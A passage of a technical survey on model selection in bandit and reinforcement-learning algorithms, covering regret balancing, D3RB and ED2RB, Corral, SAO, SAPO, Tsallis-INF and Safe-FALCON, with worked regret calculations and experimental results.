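### A heuristic with bound √n and a backup with bound 5√n

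Suppose the heuristic's candidate bound is √n, the backup's is 5√n, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bounds are equal when the heuristic has acted 25 times as often as the backup, so the backup acts about once every 26 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the backup acts about 385 times and the heuristic about 9,615. If both bounds hold, each learner loses at most about 98, for a total of about 196. Running alone, the backup could lose up to 500 and the heuristic up to 100.

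If the heuristic's bound is false, it may lose far more than 98 without failing the test. For a heuristic H that passes, the test and the margins together imply

Reg_H/n_H ≤ Reg_B/n_B + R_H(n_H)/n_H + 2w_H + 2w_B,

where B is the backup. The monitor can only compare the heuristic with the backup, which is still learning and may lose 98 in 385 rounds, or 0.25 per round. A heuristic that loses as much per round loses about 2,450 in its 9,615 rounds.

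The general regret bound contains the same effect. If the best well-specified learner has the bound d\*√n, the smallest candidate bound is √n, and B learners are misspecified, Pacchiano and colleagues bound the total regret by order

(M + √B·d\*)·d\*√T.

With M = 2, B = 1 and d\* = 5, this is seven times the backup's bound of 5√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound still grows as √T, so balancing has a no-harm guarantee in that sense, but it also grows with the square of d\*. If the backup is OFUL, with a bound of order d√T, and the heuristic's bound is √T, the guarantee becomes d²√T. The guarantee of TS-MR, which checks the confidence set instead of the rewards, stays at order d√T.

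The margins increase the regret further. For two learners and δ = 0.05, a proof in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2024) implies margins of about 0.106 after 385 rounds and 0.022 after 9,615. With these margins included, the inequality above limits total regret only to about 5,100 of a possible 10,000.

Detection can be slow. The greedy learner from the first section is stuck on an arm with mean 0.5 while the other arm has mean 0.6. Even if the backup played the better arm every time, the test would reject the greedy learner only after about 19,500 rounds. By then, the greedy learner would have lost about 1,900 in reward compared with playing the better arm.

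A more cautious candidate bound for the heuristic limits this damage. If both learners have the bound 5√n, each acts in half of the rounds, and the general bound falls from seven times the backup's bound to three times. The stuck greedy learner would lose about 870 before being eliminated. But the backup acts more often even when the heuristic is good. If the heuristic's true regret is at most √n, total regret over 10,000 rounds may reach about 420 instead of 196.

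### When the heuristic fails by a wide margin

The general bound covers heuristics that are only slightly worse than promised, which are the hardest to detect. If a misspecified heuristic loses at least Δ per round on average, the test eliminates it after a number of rounds that hardly depends on T. Its total loss then stops growing. For candidate bounds d_i√n, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that total regret is at most of order

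M·d\*√T + (d\*⁴ + d\*·d_H)/Δ,

where d_H belongs to the heuristic, the only misspecified learner here. In the example this is 10√T + 630/Δ, so the part that grows with T is only twice the backup's bound.

The fixed part can still be large. With Δ = 0.1 it is 6,300, and the wide-margin bound is lower than the general one only after about 64,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the wide-margin bound is about 16,300 and the general bound about 35,000. Both bounds leave out constants, so the 64,000 figure is only a rough guide.

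### The √T barrier

Some heuristics have regret far below √T. Greedy choice with diverse contexts, for example, has regret of order log T. A rule that selects between learners by their rewards alone can't preserve this advantage in general. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) constructs two learners, one with zero regret, for which every selection rule has regret of order at least √T/log T.

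In this construction, the other learner's loss per round shrinks like 1/(√t·log t), and the selection rule has to detect this gap from noisy rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1 with probability near one half, one observation carries at most 3Δ² of information about a gap of Δ. The information per round is then of order 1/(t·log²t), and the total stays finite however long the run is. The rule therefore always has a fixed chance of selecting the wrong learner. The losses add up to order √T/log T over T rounds.

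*Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) shows that the barrier also applies to ordinary, well-behaved learners. If a learner with regret of order √T also has access to the best arm, no selection rule can guarantee regret below √T, even if another learner is an optimistic algorithm that would do better alone. The barrier also remains if every learner has regret below √T but its guarantee holds only at the end of the run, not in every round.

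The wide-margin assumption removes the barrier by ruling out gaps that shrink to zero. If the candidate bounds grow like n^(1/3) and every misspecified learner loses a fixed amount per round, balancing keeps total regret at order T^(1/3). Greedy-First avoids the barrier by monitoring the contexts instead of the rewards. If the backup's own bound is of order √T, as OFUL's is, the barrier limits how much a good heuristic can improve the worst-case guarantee but doesn't worsen it.

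### D3RB and ED2RB: estimating the bound from the rewards

Candidate bounds are hard to choose. If the heuristic's bound is too low, the test may permanently eliminate a learner that is better than the backup. For instance, a heuristic with true regret of 2√n and a candidate bound of √n is misspecified, even though its regret is less than half of what the backup may incur. If a poor learner's bound is too high, it can stay active for a long time. Theoretical bounds don't solve the problem because their constants are usually far too large.

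Pacchiano, Rao and their co-authors prove that if the best learner's regret grows like T^x, a selection rule that knows neither x nor the best arm's mean reward can't always achieve that rate. The 2024 paper's two rules, D3RB (Doubling Data-Driven Regret Balancing) and ED2RB (Estimating Data-Driven Regret Balancing), therefore fix the growth rate at √n and estimate only the factor in front of it, called the regret coefficient. The coefficient is the learner's realised regret divided by √n, or a minimum value d_min if that is higher. Realised regret is the regret in the current run, whereas expected regret is the average over all possible runs.

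D3RB starts every learner with an estimated coefficient of d_min, usually 1, and picks the learner with the smallest coefficient × √n to act. It then applies the elimination test with this value as the candidate bound. If the learner fails the test, D3RB doubles the learner's coefficient but keeps the learner active. After one doubling, a learner reaches a given bound in a quarter as many rounds, so it acts a quarter as often relative to the others.

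ED2RB estimates the coefficient directly. It takes the highest lower limit on μ\* from any learner, subtracts the current learner's average reward and margin, and multiplies the difference by √n. The value used to choose the next learner can never fall and can at most double in one round, since sudden jumps would upset the balance.

For both algorithms, Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret of at most order

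M·d\*√T + √M·d\*²√T,

where d\* now comes from the learner with the smallest realised coefficient. In D3RB, the proof uses each learner's highest coefficient during the run. ED2RB's proof can use later, lower values, which helps with learners that start slowly and then stop losing reward. The square of d\* remains, and earlier work by Marinov and Zimmert shows that no selection rule can replace it with d\* in general. If the designer knows d\* roughly, setting d_min to that value makes the dependence linear.

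### Turning an unreliable greedy learner into a robust one

Realised regret matters most for learners whose results vary greatly between runs. Greedy choice is such a learner, since most of its expected regret comes from the runs in which it gets stuck. If several copies start independently, a selection rule can give most rounds to a lucky copy and so have lower expected regret than any copy alone.

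The 2024 experiments tested this on a five-armed bandit with Gaussian noise. All learners were copies of the same greedy algorithm, so they differed only by luck. The table gives the average regret over 100 repetitions, and the ranges are two standard errors. "Balancing on a grid" is the original algorithm with several versions of each learner, each with a different candidate bound.

| Selection rule | Regret |
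|---|---|
| D3RB | 431 ± 182 |
| ED2RB | 560 ± 240 |
| UCB | 574 ± 34 |
| Corral | 5,498 ± 340 |
| Exp3 | 5,892 ± 356 |
| Greedy | 6,404 ± 1,102 |
| Balancing on a grid | 6,452 ± 230 |

D3RB, ED2RB and UCB did much better than a single greedy learner. The differences among these three were within sampling error. The grid did poorly because it multiplied the number of learners, and each needed its own rounds.

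A second version with rewards of 0 or 1 was less favourable. ED2RB's regret was 3,765 ± 2,834 and D3RB's was 6,694 ± 3,738, compared with 8,972 ± 818 for Corral. UCB, which had done well before, had the highest regret, at 17,174. D3RB or ED2RB had the lowest regret in 15 of the paper's 18 tasks, most of which involved choosing exploration settings or the number of features.

Few copies are needed if their failures are independent. If each copy gets stuck with probability γ, all M copies get stuck with probability γ^M. For γ = 0.2, three copies reduce this to 0.008. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025) show in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* that with log δ/log γ copies, rounded up, D3RB achieves its regret bound with probability at least 1 − δ. But the bound grows in proportion to M. Copies also can't help if they all fail for the same reason, such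 as a wrong prior they share.

### Selecting learners during reinforcement-learning training

In deep reinforcement learning, engineers usually choose settings by training many agents separately and keeping the best. A selection rule can instead divide a single training budget among the agents while they learn. Each agent is a learner, and a round is one or more training episodes. Most of these agents have no useful regret bound, so the data-driven rules suit them better than the original rule.

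Afshar and Pacchiano (2024), in *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied six selection rules to PPO, a standard training algorithm, on a simulated humanoid robot. The rules chose among ten agents that differed only in learning rate, from 0.01 down to 0.0000005. D3RB and ED2RB reached the highest rewards. UCB settled on a learning rate that was best early in training and kept choosing it after it no longer was. UCB assumes that each agent's average reward stays constant, but that average changes as the agent trains. The experiment used only three random seeds per rule.

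Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, used D3RB to choose among shaping rewards, which are extra training signals that make a difficult task easier to learn. For example, a robot that must find an exit might also be rewarded for avoiding obstacles, but if the reward is badly chosen, the robot can learn to avoid obstacles and never look for the exit. GPT-4 wrote 4, 8 or 16 candidate rewards for each of six simulated control tasks, and D3RB decided which policy to train next. At the largest budget, the selected policies earned 56% more task reward than those from the usual method, which trains a policy fully on each candidate. ORSO also reached the performance of human-designed rewards about as fast as the usual method did with up to eight graphics processors in parallel.

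In ORSO, D3RB had the best average result among the selection rules, with Exp3 close behind. Even simple rules, such as trying every candidate briefly and then committing to one, did much better than training fully on each. Much of the gain therefore comes from dividing the budget adaptively rather than from regret balancing itself. D3RB's advantage was clearer with 48 and 96 candidates on a simulated four-legged robot, where it consistently found a good signal. The greedier rules depended more on luck, and Exp3 used too much of the budget exploring.

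In their 2025 paper, Afshar and Pacchiano had D3RB choose among three network architectures for agents learning Atari games. D3RB's reward was comparable to that of the best architecture trained alone, again with three seeds. Its division of the training rounds was less decisive:

| Game | Best architecture | Second architecture | Third architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 43% | 29% | 28% |
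| Ms. Pac-Man | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| Asterix | 46% | 29% | 25% |
| Pong | 58% | 21% | 21% |

The third architecture failed in almost all the games when trained alone, but still received between 19% and 28% of the rounds. According to a theorem in the same paper, each agent's share is proportional to 1/d², where d is its regret coefficient. Coefficients of 1, 2 and 4 would give shares of 76%, 19% and 5%. The theorem states this as an equality, but its proof balances the estimated bounds only to within a factor of three, so actual shares can be much more even.

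### Corral: adaptive weights instead of a test

Corral keeps a probability for each learner, draws one at random in each round, and adjusts the probabilities according to the losses, without ever classifying a learner as misspecified. Agarwal, Luo and colleagues designed it in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016) for settings that include adversarial rewards, where average rewards from different rounds can't be meaningfully compared.

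The main difficulty is that a learner chosen with low probability receives little data. If a learner explores at first and would do well later, its early losses make it less likely to be chosen, and it may never collect the data it needs to improve. Exp3 makes this worse because its probabilities fall exponentially with the accumulated loss. Forcing Exp3 to try every learner regularly prevents this, but then total regret rises to order T^(2/3) even if every learner has regret of order √T.

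Corral uses a gentler formula. If L_i is the estimated total loss of learner i and η the learning rate, its probability is roughly

p_i = 1/(η·L_i + Z),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two learners and η·L is 0 for one and 10 for the other. Corral gives the worse learner a probability of about 9%, whereas Exp3 would give it about 0.005%. Corral also raises a learner's own learning rate whenever its probability falls past certain levels. If the learner then improves, its probability recovers faster.

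Even so, a good regret bound for a learner on its own isn't enough. Agarwal and colleagues construct two learners, one of which has constant regret when it runs alone, such that every method of combining them has regret proportional to T. The behaviour of these learners changes completely when they act only some of the time. Corral therefore requires stability, meaning that a learner's regret may grow only moderately when it sees rare, rescaled rewards. Many standard algorithms meet this condition, some after small changes. If R_i(T) is the regret bound of a stable learner, Corral's regret is then of order

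√(MT) + M·R_i(T),

but only if the designer sets the learning rate using R_i(T).

Stochastic Corral, which Pacchiano, Rao and their co-authors introduced, removes the stability condition when contexts and rewards come from fixed distributions. Each time the rule selects a learner, the learner acts once normally and then once more using a policy drawn at random from those it has used so far. Only the second reward affects the selection probabilities. The repeated policy's expected loss is at most on the order of the learner's average past loss, which shrinks as the learner gains experience, so a learner that has to wait for its next turn doesn't suddenly get worse. The drawback is that the algorithm must store every past policy.

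The table compares the regret bounds of balancing and Stochastic Corral for the earlier example, leaving out constants and logarithms. The backup's bound alone is 5√T.

| Selection rule | Heuristic's regret is at most √n | Heuristic fails |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing, candidate bounds √n and 5√n | 2√T | 35√T |
| Balancing, both candidate bounds 5√n | 4√T | 15√T |
| Stochastic Corral, tuned for regret √T | 6√T | 40√T |
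| Stochastic Corral, tuned for regret 5√T | 9√T | 16√T |

The missing constants make small differences meaningless. But in both methods, settings that benefit more from a good heuristic protect less against a bad one. Only balancing has a bound below the backup's own when the heuristic is good, because Corral's random choices keep adding regret.

Corral's experimental results also depend on tuning. On the task with copies of a greedy learner, a tenfold increase in the learning rate reduced its regret from 5,498 to 2,598. With that higher rate, Corral had less than half D3RB's regret on two other tasks, although D3RB did better on most.

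A third approach, from *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (Cutkosky, Das and Purohit, 2020), treats the learners as arms of a UCB algorithm. Each learner's candidate bound, divided by the number of rounds in which it has acted, becomes part of its confidence radius. The elimination test compares a learner only with its own history, and discards it if its rewards fall below its running average by more in total than its candidate bound allows. A greedy learner that gets stuck in the first few rounds would pass this test forever, because its rewards stay steady. It loses control only when its confidence radius shrinks enough to bring its UCB index below another learner's. The designer can also weight the learners unequally to tighten the guarantee for a favoured one, such as the backup.

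### Data for the learner that rarely acts

Balancing prevents complete starvation, because an active learner acts again as soon as its candidate bound is the smallest. Each learner's internal round count advances only when it acts. With fixed reward distributions, a learner that has acted 385 times has therefore had the same experience as one that ran alone for 385 rounds, so balancing needs no stability condition. But in the worked example, the backup learns from less than 4% of the data, so if the heuristic fails after 10,000 rounds, the backup that takes over is almost untrained.

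OFUL could avoid this by learning from every round, since its guarantee holds no matter which learner collected the data. Its regret over the n rounds it plays itself is still of order d√n, up to logarithms, so the elimination test remains valid. The backup would then be well trained when it takes over. It would also usually lose less during the run, which would make the comparison stricter.

Sharing data is harder for reinforcement-learning agents, whose actions determine which states they see. Afshar and Pacchiano suggest importance sampling, which reweights an episode by how much more or less likely the other agent would have been to take the same actions. The estimate is correct on average, but the weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If the other agent is 10% more likely to take the action at each of 100 steps, the weight is about 13,800, so a few episodes can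 dominate the estimate. Afshar and Pacchiano leave the analysis of such sharing to future work.

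## SAO, SAPO and Safe-FALCON: switching when the data contradict the learner's assumptions

Some learners have a strong guarantee that depends on a single assumption about the rewards. A monitor can check for evidence that this assumption is false, whereas regret balancing compares the learner with others. SAO and SAPO check whether the rewards are random draws from fixed distributions, and Safe-FALCON checks whether a wrong reward model is causing losses.

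### Stochastic and adversarial rewards

On any one problem with stochastic rewards, UCB1's regret grows only like log T. In the adversarial model, where rewards can be arbitrary, regret compares the algorithm with the single arm that would have earned the most over the whole run. An oblivious adversary fixes all rewards in advance, while an adaptive adversary can react to the algorithm's past choices.

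UCB1 fails against an adversary because its choices are predictable. With two arms, the adversary can give a reward of 0 to the arm UCB1 is about to play and 1 to the other. Over T rounds, UCB1 then earns nothing, while the better arm would have earned at least T/2. Exp3 avoids this by choosing at random, but its original version has regret of order √T even when the rewards are stochastic.

SAO ("Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal") comes close to the better guarantee in each setting, stochastic or adversarial, without requiring advance knowledge of which one applies. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) introduced it in *The best of both worlds* as a one-way switch from a heuristic learner that assumes stochastic rewards to a backup, Exp3.P. This version of Exp3 has a √T regret bound that holds with high probability, even against an adaptive adversary.

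### How SAO works with two arms

SAO keeps two averages for each arm. The plain average is the mean of the rewards it has received from the arm. For the weighted average, it divides each of those rewards by the probability of choosing the arm in that round, sums the results, and divides by t, the number of rounds so far.

Let C = 12·ln T. The two-arm version works as follows:

1. Play each arm with probability 1/2 until the weighted averages differ by at least 24C/√t. Call the number of rounds this takes N, and call the leading arm arm 1.
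2. In each later round t, play arm 2 with probability N/(2t) and arm 1 otherwise.
3. After each of these rounds, check that arm 1's weighted average is higher than arm 2's by between 8C/√N and 40C/√N. Also check that the plain and weighted averages differ by at most 6C/√t for arm 1 and 6C/√N for arm 2.
4. If any check fails, give all remaining rounds to Exp3.P.

The probability of playing arm 2 is 1/2 just after exploration, 1/20 in round 10N and 1/200 in round 100N. In a run of 100N rounds, the learner plays arm 2 about 2.3N times after exploration. This keeps regret low if arm 2 is bad and still lets the learner notice if arm 2 improves.

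### Why SAO compares two averages

The weighted average estimates what an arm would have earned if SAO had played it in every round, which is the benchmark in the adversarial model. The plain average measures what SAO earned per play of that arm. If the rewards are stochastic, both averages approach the arm's mean reward.

If the rewards change over time, the plain and weighted averages can differ, because SAO plays arm 2 more often early in the run. Suppose arm 2's reward is 0 during exploration and 1 afterwards. By round 10N, its true average over all rounds is 0.9, and so is its weighted average, apart from random error. Its plain average is about 0.7, because a large share of its plays were during exploration.

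The proof for the adversarial model uses the checks to relate SAO's reward to the benchmark. With high probability, the weighted averages are within 3C/√t of the true average for arm 1 and within 3C/√N for arm 2, so the errors total at most 6C/√N. As long as arm 1's weighted average exceeds arm 2's by at least 8C/√N, arm 1 has been the better arm so far, and it is enough to bound regret against arm 1.

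The remaining checks limit the loss per play to order C/√t for arm 1 and C/√N for arm 2. SAO plays arm 1 at most t times and arm 2 at most on the order of N·log T times, so its total loss is at most of order

t·C/√t + N·log T·C/√N = C·(√t + √N·log T).

This is at most of order √T·(log T)². If Exp3.P takes over, it adds regret of order √T.

The checks must also rarely raise a false alarm on stochastic data, because a false alarm can raise regret from a power of log T to order √T. The limits 8 and 40 keep false alarms rare. Exploration ends when the estimated gap reaches about 24C/√N. In the stochastic model, this estimate is off by at most 8C/√N with high probability, so the true gap is between 16C/√N and 32C/√N. Later estimates have the same error bound, so they stay between 8C/√N and 40C/√N.

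### SAO's guarantees and its long exploration

With more than two arms, SAO starts with all of them and drops them one by one as they turn out to be worse. It still plays dropped arms occasionally for the checks. If Δ is the smallest gap, Bubeck and Slivkins prove regret of at most order

- K·log K·(log T)²/Δ in the stochastic model
- √(KT)·(log T)^(3/2)·log K in the adversarial model.

Up to logarithms, the second bound is a no-harm guarantee.

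SAO's constants make it impractical. With two arms whose means are 0.6 and 0.5, SAO drops the worse arm when its estimated disadvantage exceeds a threshold, but this threshold takes about 1.6 million rounds to fall to 0.1. In a run of a million rounds, SAO therefore plays both arms equally often throughout and has a regret of about 50,000, while UCB1's upper bound on regret is about 1,100. The simpler two-arm version of SAO would finish exploring only in runs of more than about four billion rounds. Bubeck and Slivkins describe SAO as a theoretical proof of concept.

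### SAPO's three tests

SAPO ("Stochastic and Adversarial Pseudo-Optimal") also eliminates arms, keeps sampling the eliminated ones, and switches permanently to Exp3.P. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, designed it to reduce the stochastic regret from order (log T)² to order log T. Any of these events triggers the switch:

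- The weighted average of an arm still in play falls outside the confidence limits from earlier rounds.
- SAPO's total reward falls too far below what the best lower confidence limit implies. The allowed shortfall is of order √(KT·log T).
- An eliminated arm repeatedly pays more than its average at the time of elimination.

The test of eliminated arms is the hardest to design, because keeping regret to order log T allows few plays of those arms. SAPO divides the time after an arm's elimination into phases and plays the arm about equally often in each phase, however long the phase is. With so few plays, each test has up to a 4% chance of missing a real improvement and up to a 21% chance of reporting a false one.

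SAPO therefore switches only after 15·ln(T/δ) detections, where δ is the allowed failure probability. With T = 10⁶ rounds and δ = 10⁻⁶, it needs 415 detections in at most 850 phases. On random data, it should make no more than about 180 detections.

Waiting for so many detections could add a lot of regret if the eliminated arm really has improved, so SAPO halves the phase length after each detection. It doubles the length after a phase without a detection. In such a phase, the eliminated arm has probably done badly, and SAPO has collected more reward than it would have by playing that arm throughout. Its regret against that arm is then negative, which offsets the possible loss in the next, longer phase.

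In the stochastic model, SAPO's regret is at most of order log T/Δ, summed over the suboptimal arms, which is the best possible order. Against an adversary, its bound is of order K√(T·log T). SAPO's constants are even larger than SAO's. In a run of a million rounds with the same δ, SAPO would have to play an arm about 1.6 million times before eliminating it, even if that arm always gave a reward of 0 and another always gave 1.

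### Why regret of order log T has a price

SAPO's adversarial bound applies only to pseudo-regret, which compares the algorithm with the arm that is best on average over all runs. Expected regret is stricter because it compares the algorithm with the best arm in each run. The two are equal if an oblivious adversary fixes the rewards without randomness, but an adaptive adversary can make different arms best in different runs.

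Auer and Chiang prove that no algorithm can avoid this limitation. If an algorithm's stochastic regret is at most of order (log T)^b with b < 2, then for any c < 1 an adaptive adversary can force expected regret of order T^c. An oblivious adversary can force regret of that size on the same algorithm with a probability that shrinks more slowly than any chosen power of 1/T. SAO's (log T)² is therefore the lowest power of log T compatible with √T regret, either in expectation against an adaptive adversary or with high probability against an oblivious one.

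The proof uses two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. The proof divides the run into phases, the first of length T^c and each later one three times as long as the one before. There are on the order of log T phases, and the algorithm can play arm 2 only about (log T)^b times in total, so in at least one phase it plays arm 2 only about (log T)^(b−1) times on average.

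From that phase on, the adversary raises arm 2's mean to 5/8. With probability about exp(−a·(log T)^(b−1)) for some constant a, the few rewards the algorithm gets from arm 2 still look like the old ones by chance, and it fails to detect the change for the whole phase. If b < 2, this probability shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/T. Since the phase is more than twice as long as all earlier phases together, the loss outweighs what the algorithm gained earlier by avoiding arm 2.

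This doesn't contradict SAPO's bound, because in most runs SAPO detects the change, moves to arm 2, and earns more than it would have by playing either arm throughout. On average, these gains offset the rare large losses. An adaptive adversary can prevent the gains by making arm 2 bad again as soon as the algorithm starts playing it more often.

*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) finds a similar difference between adaptive and oblivious adversaries when an algorithm must compete with both the best fixed arm and the best arm in each round. No algorithm can achieve the optimal bound for both against an adaptive adversary. Against an oblivious adversary, an algorithm can achieve both if the rewards contain no noise and the learner knows how many times they may change. As in SAPO, the gains from detecting a change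 make up for the extra exploration.

Robustness can also worsen results when the only goal is to name the best arm at the end. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) show in *Best of both worlds* that a learner that must withstand adversarial rewards can achieve the optimal error rate on only some stochastic problems.

### Tsallis-INF: both guarantees without a switch

Tsallis-INF achieves the best possible order of pseudo-regret in both settings without testing anything. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, use a single formula for the probability of each arm in round t:

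w_i = 4 / (η·(L_i − z))², with η = 2/√t.

Here L_i is the arm's estimated total loss (a loss is 1 minus a reward), and z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like SAO's weighted averages, the estimates divide by the arm's probability.

In the stochastic model, Tsallis-INF plays a suboptimal arm with probability about 1/(Δ²t) in round t, because the arm's estimated cumulative loss exceeds the best arm's by about Δt. For a gap of Δ = 0.1, that probability is 1% in round 10,000. Playing the arm therefore adds about 1/(Δt) to the expected regret in round t, which sums to about log T/Δ over T rounds. SAO's probability of playing arm 2 also shrinks like 1/t, but only after a test has classified the arm as worse. In Tsallis-INF, the probability rises again automatically if the arm improves.

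The proof uses one bound for both settings. Up to smaller terms, regret is at most the sum of c·√(w/t) over all rounds and suboptimal arms, for a constant c. In the adversarial model, this sum is of order √(KT). In the stochastic model, regret also equals the sum of Δw, so twice the bound minus this sum is still an upper bound on regret. Each term satisfies

2c·√(w/t) − Δw ≤ c²/(Δt),

and these terms add up to order log T/Δ.

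The constants in Tsallis-INF's regret bounds are also small. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bounds are about 750 in the stochastic model and 5,700 in the adversarial model. In experiments with average losses near 0.5, Tsallis-INF did better than UCB1 and Exp3 and only slightly worse than Thompson sampling. In a constructed environment where the means shifted but the gaps stayed fixed, UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

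It also handles data that are stochastic except for limited tampering. If the tampering changes the rewards by a total of A, the regret bound rises by at most order A, and for large A with two arms, by only order √(A·log T/Δ). SAO would instead switch to Exp3.P for the rest of the run if the tampering triggered one of its checks.

Zhang (2026) notes in *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret...* that later work removed the original proof's assumption that only one arm is best. Zhang's algorithm, which adapts Tsallis-INF, has adversarial regret of order √(KL\*) + K, where L\* is the best arm's total loss. If the best arm has a loss of 1 in 1% of the T rounds and 0 in the rest, √(KL\*) is a tenth of √(KT). The algorithm also keeps logarithmic regret in the stochastic model when there is a single best arm.

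So for ordinary bandits, switching between a stochastic and an adversarial algorithm no longer has an advantage if the goal is low pseudo-regret. SAO's guarantee is still stronger in one respect, because it also bounds actual regret against an adaptive adversary with high probability. Tsallis-INF also can't guard an existing heuristic, because it replaces the heuristic with a rule that treats the arms as unrelated and so can't use features, texts or prior knowledge.

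### Tests without a permanent switch

Recent algorithms for more complex problems still use tests. Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2022), in *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection*, extend regret balancing to a sequence of linear learners that each use more features than the one before. Corral can't combine a √T guarantee with a logarithmic one, because its selection among learners itself adds regret of order √T. Their algorithm instead balances the learners and tests for misspecified ones. Its regret depends on the number of features that matter in the adversarial case, but on the total number of features in the stochastic case. They prove that the dependence on the total is generally unavoidable if the algorithm must also choose among the learners.

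DUET, the algorithm in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), mixes a learner with an existing baseline policy. It handles problems in which each action combines several arms, such as the roads on a route. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds a budget, DUET doubles the budget, restarts the learner and gives it less weight. If the baseline has done much worse than the best fixed action, DUET doubles the learner's weight. Exceeding the budget therefore never excludes the learner permanently.

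DUET's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against an adversary and of order a power of log T in the stochastic model. Its expected loss relative to the baseline is at most of order log T. These guarantees require the baseline to play every arm with positive probability.

### Safe-FALCON: when the reward model is wrong

Many contextual bandit algorithms fit a model of the rewards and assume realizability, meaning that the true reward function belongs to the chosen model class. FALCON+, by Simchi-Levi and Xu, has optimal regret if realizability holds. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, show how FALCON+ can fail when realizability does not hold and add a one-way switch to limit the resulting regret.

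In their example, the context x is a random number between 0 and 1. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while arm 2's mean is always 0.5. FALCON+ wrongly assumes that rewards are linear in x. If it has data on arm 1 for all contexts, its best fit for that arm's reward is 1.5x − 0.25. This line crosses arm 2's mean of 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the resulting policy is optimal even though the model is wrong.

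But that policy plays arm 1 almost only when x is above 0.5, where its mean reward is 1. The next fit is then close to a constant 1, so FALCON+ may start playing arm 1 in every context, which loses 0.25 per round on average. This provides data from all contexts again, and the cycle repeats. In 50 simulations, average regret fell at first and then rose again as FALCON+ explored less.

Safe-FALCON adds a check and a fallback to FALCON+:

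1. Divide the run into epochs, each ending at twice the round number of the one before. At the start of an epoch, fit a model to the previous epoch's data.
2. In each round, play every arm other than the predicted best with probability 1/(K + γg), where g is its predicted disadvantage. Play the predicted best arm otherwise. The parameter γ grows as the expected estimation error shrinks.
3. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds of each epoch, and at its end, compare the total reward so far with a threshold.
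4. If the total is lower, return to the policy of an earlier epoch and keep it for the rest of the run.

With two arms and g = 0.3, the probability in step 2 is 20% for γ = 10 and about 3% for γ = 100.

To set the threshold, Safe-FALCON computes a lower confidence limit on the average reward of each completed epoch's policy. Let l be the highest of these limits. The threshold in round t is t·l, minus the regret that FALCON+ could have accumulated by then if its model class were correct, minus a margin for noise. A total reward below the threshold is therefore unlikely if the model class is correct. The fallback is the policy whose limit is l.

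SAO switches to an algorithm with its own guarantee, while Safe-FALCON switches back to an earlier version of the heuristic learner, frozen at a point when it was performing well.

### What model error adds to regret

Let √B be the average model error, meaning the root-mean-square error of the best model in the class under the least favourable way of choosing actions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that Safe-FALCON's regret is at most of order

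√(KB)·T + the regret bound of FALCON+ under realizability.

In early epochs the estimation error is larger than the model error, so FALCON+ performs about as well as it would with a correct model class. When the two errors become similar, the policy FALCON+ is using loses at most on the order of √(KB) per round. Later policies may be worse, but by then l is at least as high as this policy's lower limit. Either the total reward stays close to what this policy would earn, or Safe-FALCON switches to a policy whose lower limit is at least as high.

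The added regret grows linearly with T. For K = 2 and √B = 0.01, it is about 140 after 10,000 rounds and 14,000 after a million, ignoring constants. In the example with the linear model, √B is at least 0.25, so the added regret is at least 0.35 per round. Always playing arm 1 loses only 0.25 per round, so the guarantee is uninformative there.

The fallback's linear term is unavoidable for any algorithm that chooses its actions through models in the class. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a matching lower bound by constructing problems on which every such algorithm loses on the order of √(KB) per round. Only a richer model class can reduce this loss, and a richer class takes more data to fit.

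In 50 simulations of the same example, Safe-FALCON detected the problem sometime after epoch 12, which began in round 4,096, and its regret stopped rising. These simulations also used a second check, on the average reward of the current epoch. The published version of this check subtracts an allowance with a constant of 20.3. At a confidence parameter of 0.05, the allowance stays above 0.25 until epochs exceed 100,000 rounds, so detecting a policy that always plays arm 1 earlier than that requires a smaller constant.

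### Testing for linearity before choosing an algorithm

OFUL, the backup in TS-MR and Greedy-MR, has a d√T regret bound when rewards are linear, but its regret can grow linearly in T when they aren't. UCB ignores the d features, so its √(KT) bound, up to logarithms, holds whether or not rewards are linear. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) uses a single test at the start to choose between OFUL and UCB.

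The RLB algorithm plays d + 1 arms k times each. It fits a linear model to the first d arms and uses the model to compute a confidence interval for the last arm's mean. It then computes a second interval directly from that arm's rewards. If the intervals overlap, RLB plays OFUL for the rest of the run, and otherwise it plays UCB. For example, suppose there are two arms with a single feature, which is 1 for the first arm and 2 for the second. If the first arm's mean is 0.3, a linear model predicts 0.6 for the second. If the second arm's measured mean is 0.4, RLB chooses UCB, provided both intervals are narrow enough not to overlap.

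The test works only if the deviation from linearity affects most arms. With 1,000 arms and 20 features, RLB tests 21 arms, so it has about a 98% chance of missing a single deviating arm. No later test would solve this problem, because Ghosh and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on all linear problems has linear regret on some problem in which only one arm deviates. The proof resembles Auer and Chiang's. If there are about √T suboptimal arms, there is at least one that the algorithm can play only a few times, so it is unlikely to notice if that arm is actually the best.

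Even when most arms deviate from a linear model, RLB's regret bound contains a term βT, where β is the probability that the chosen arms happen to fit one. The bound is sublinear only if β is zero or shrinks as T grows.

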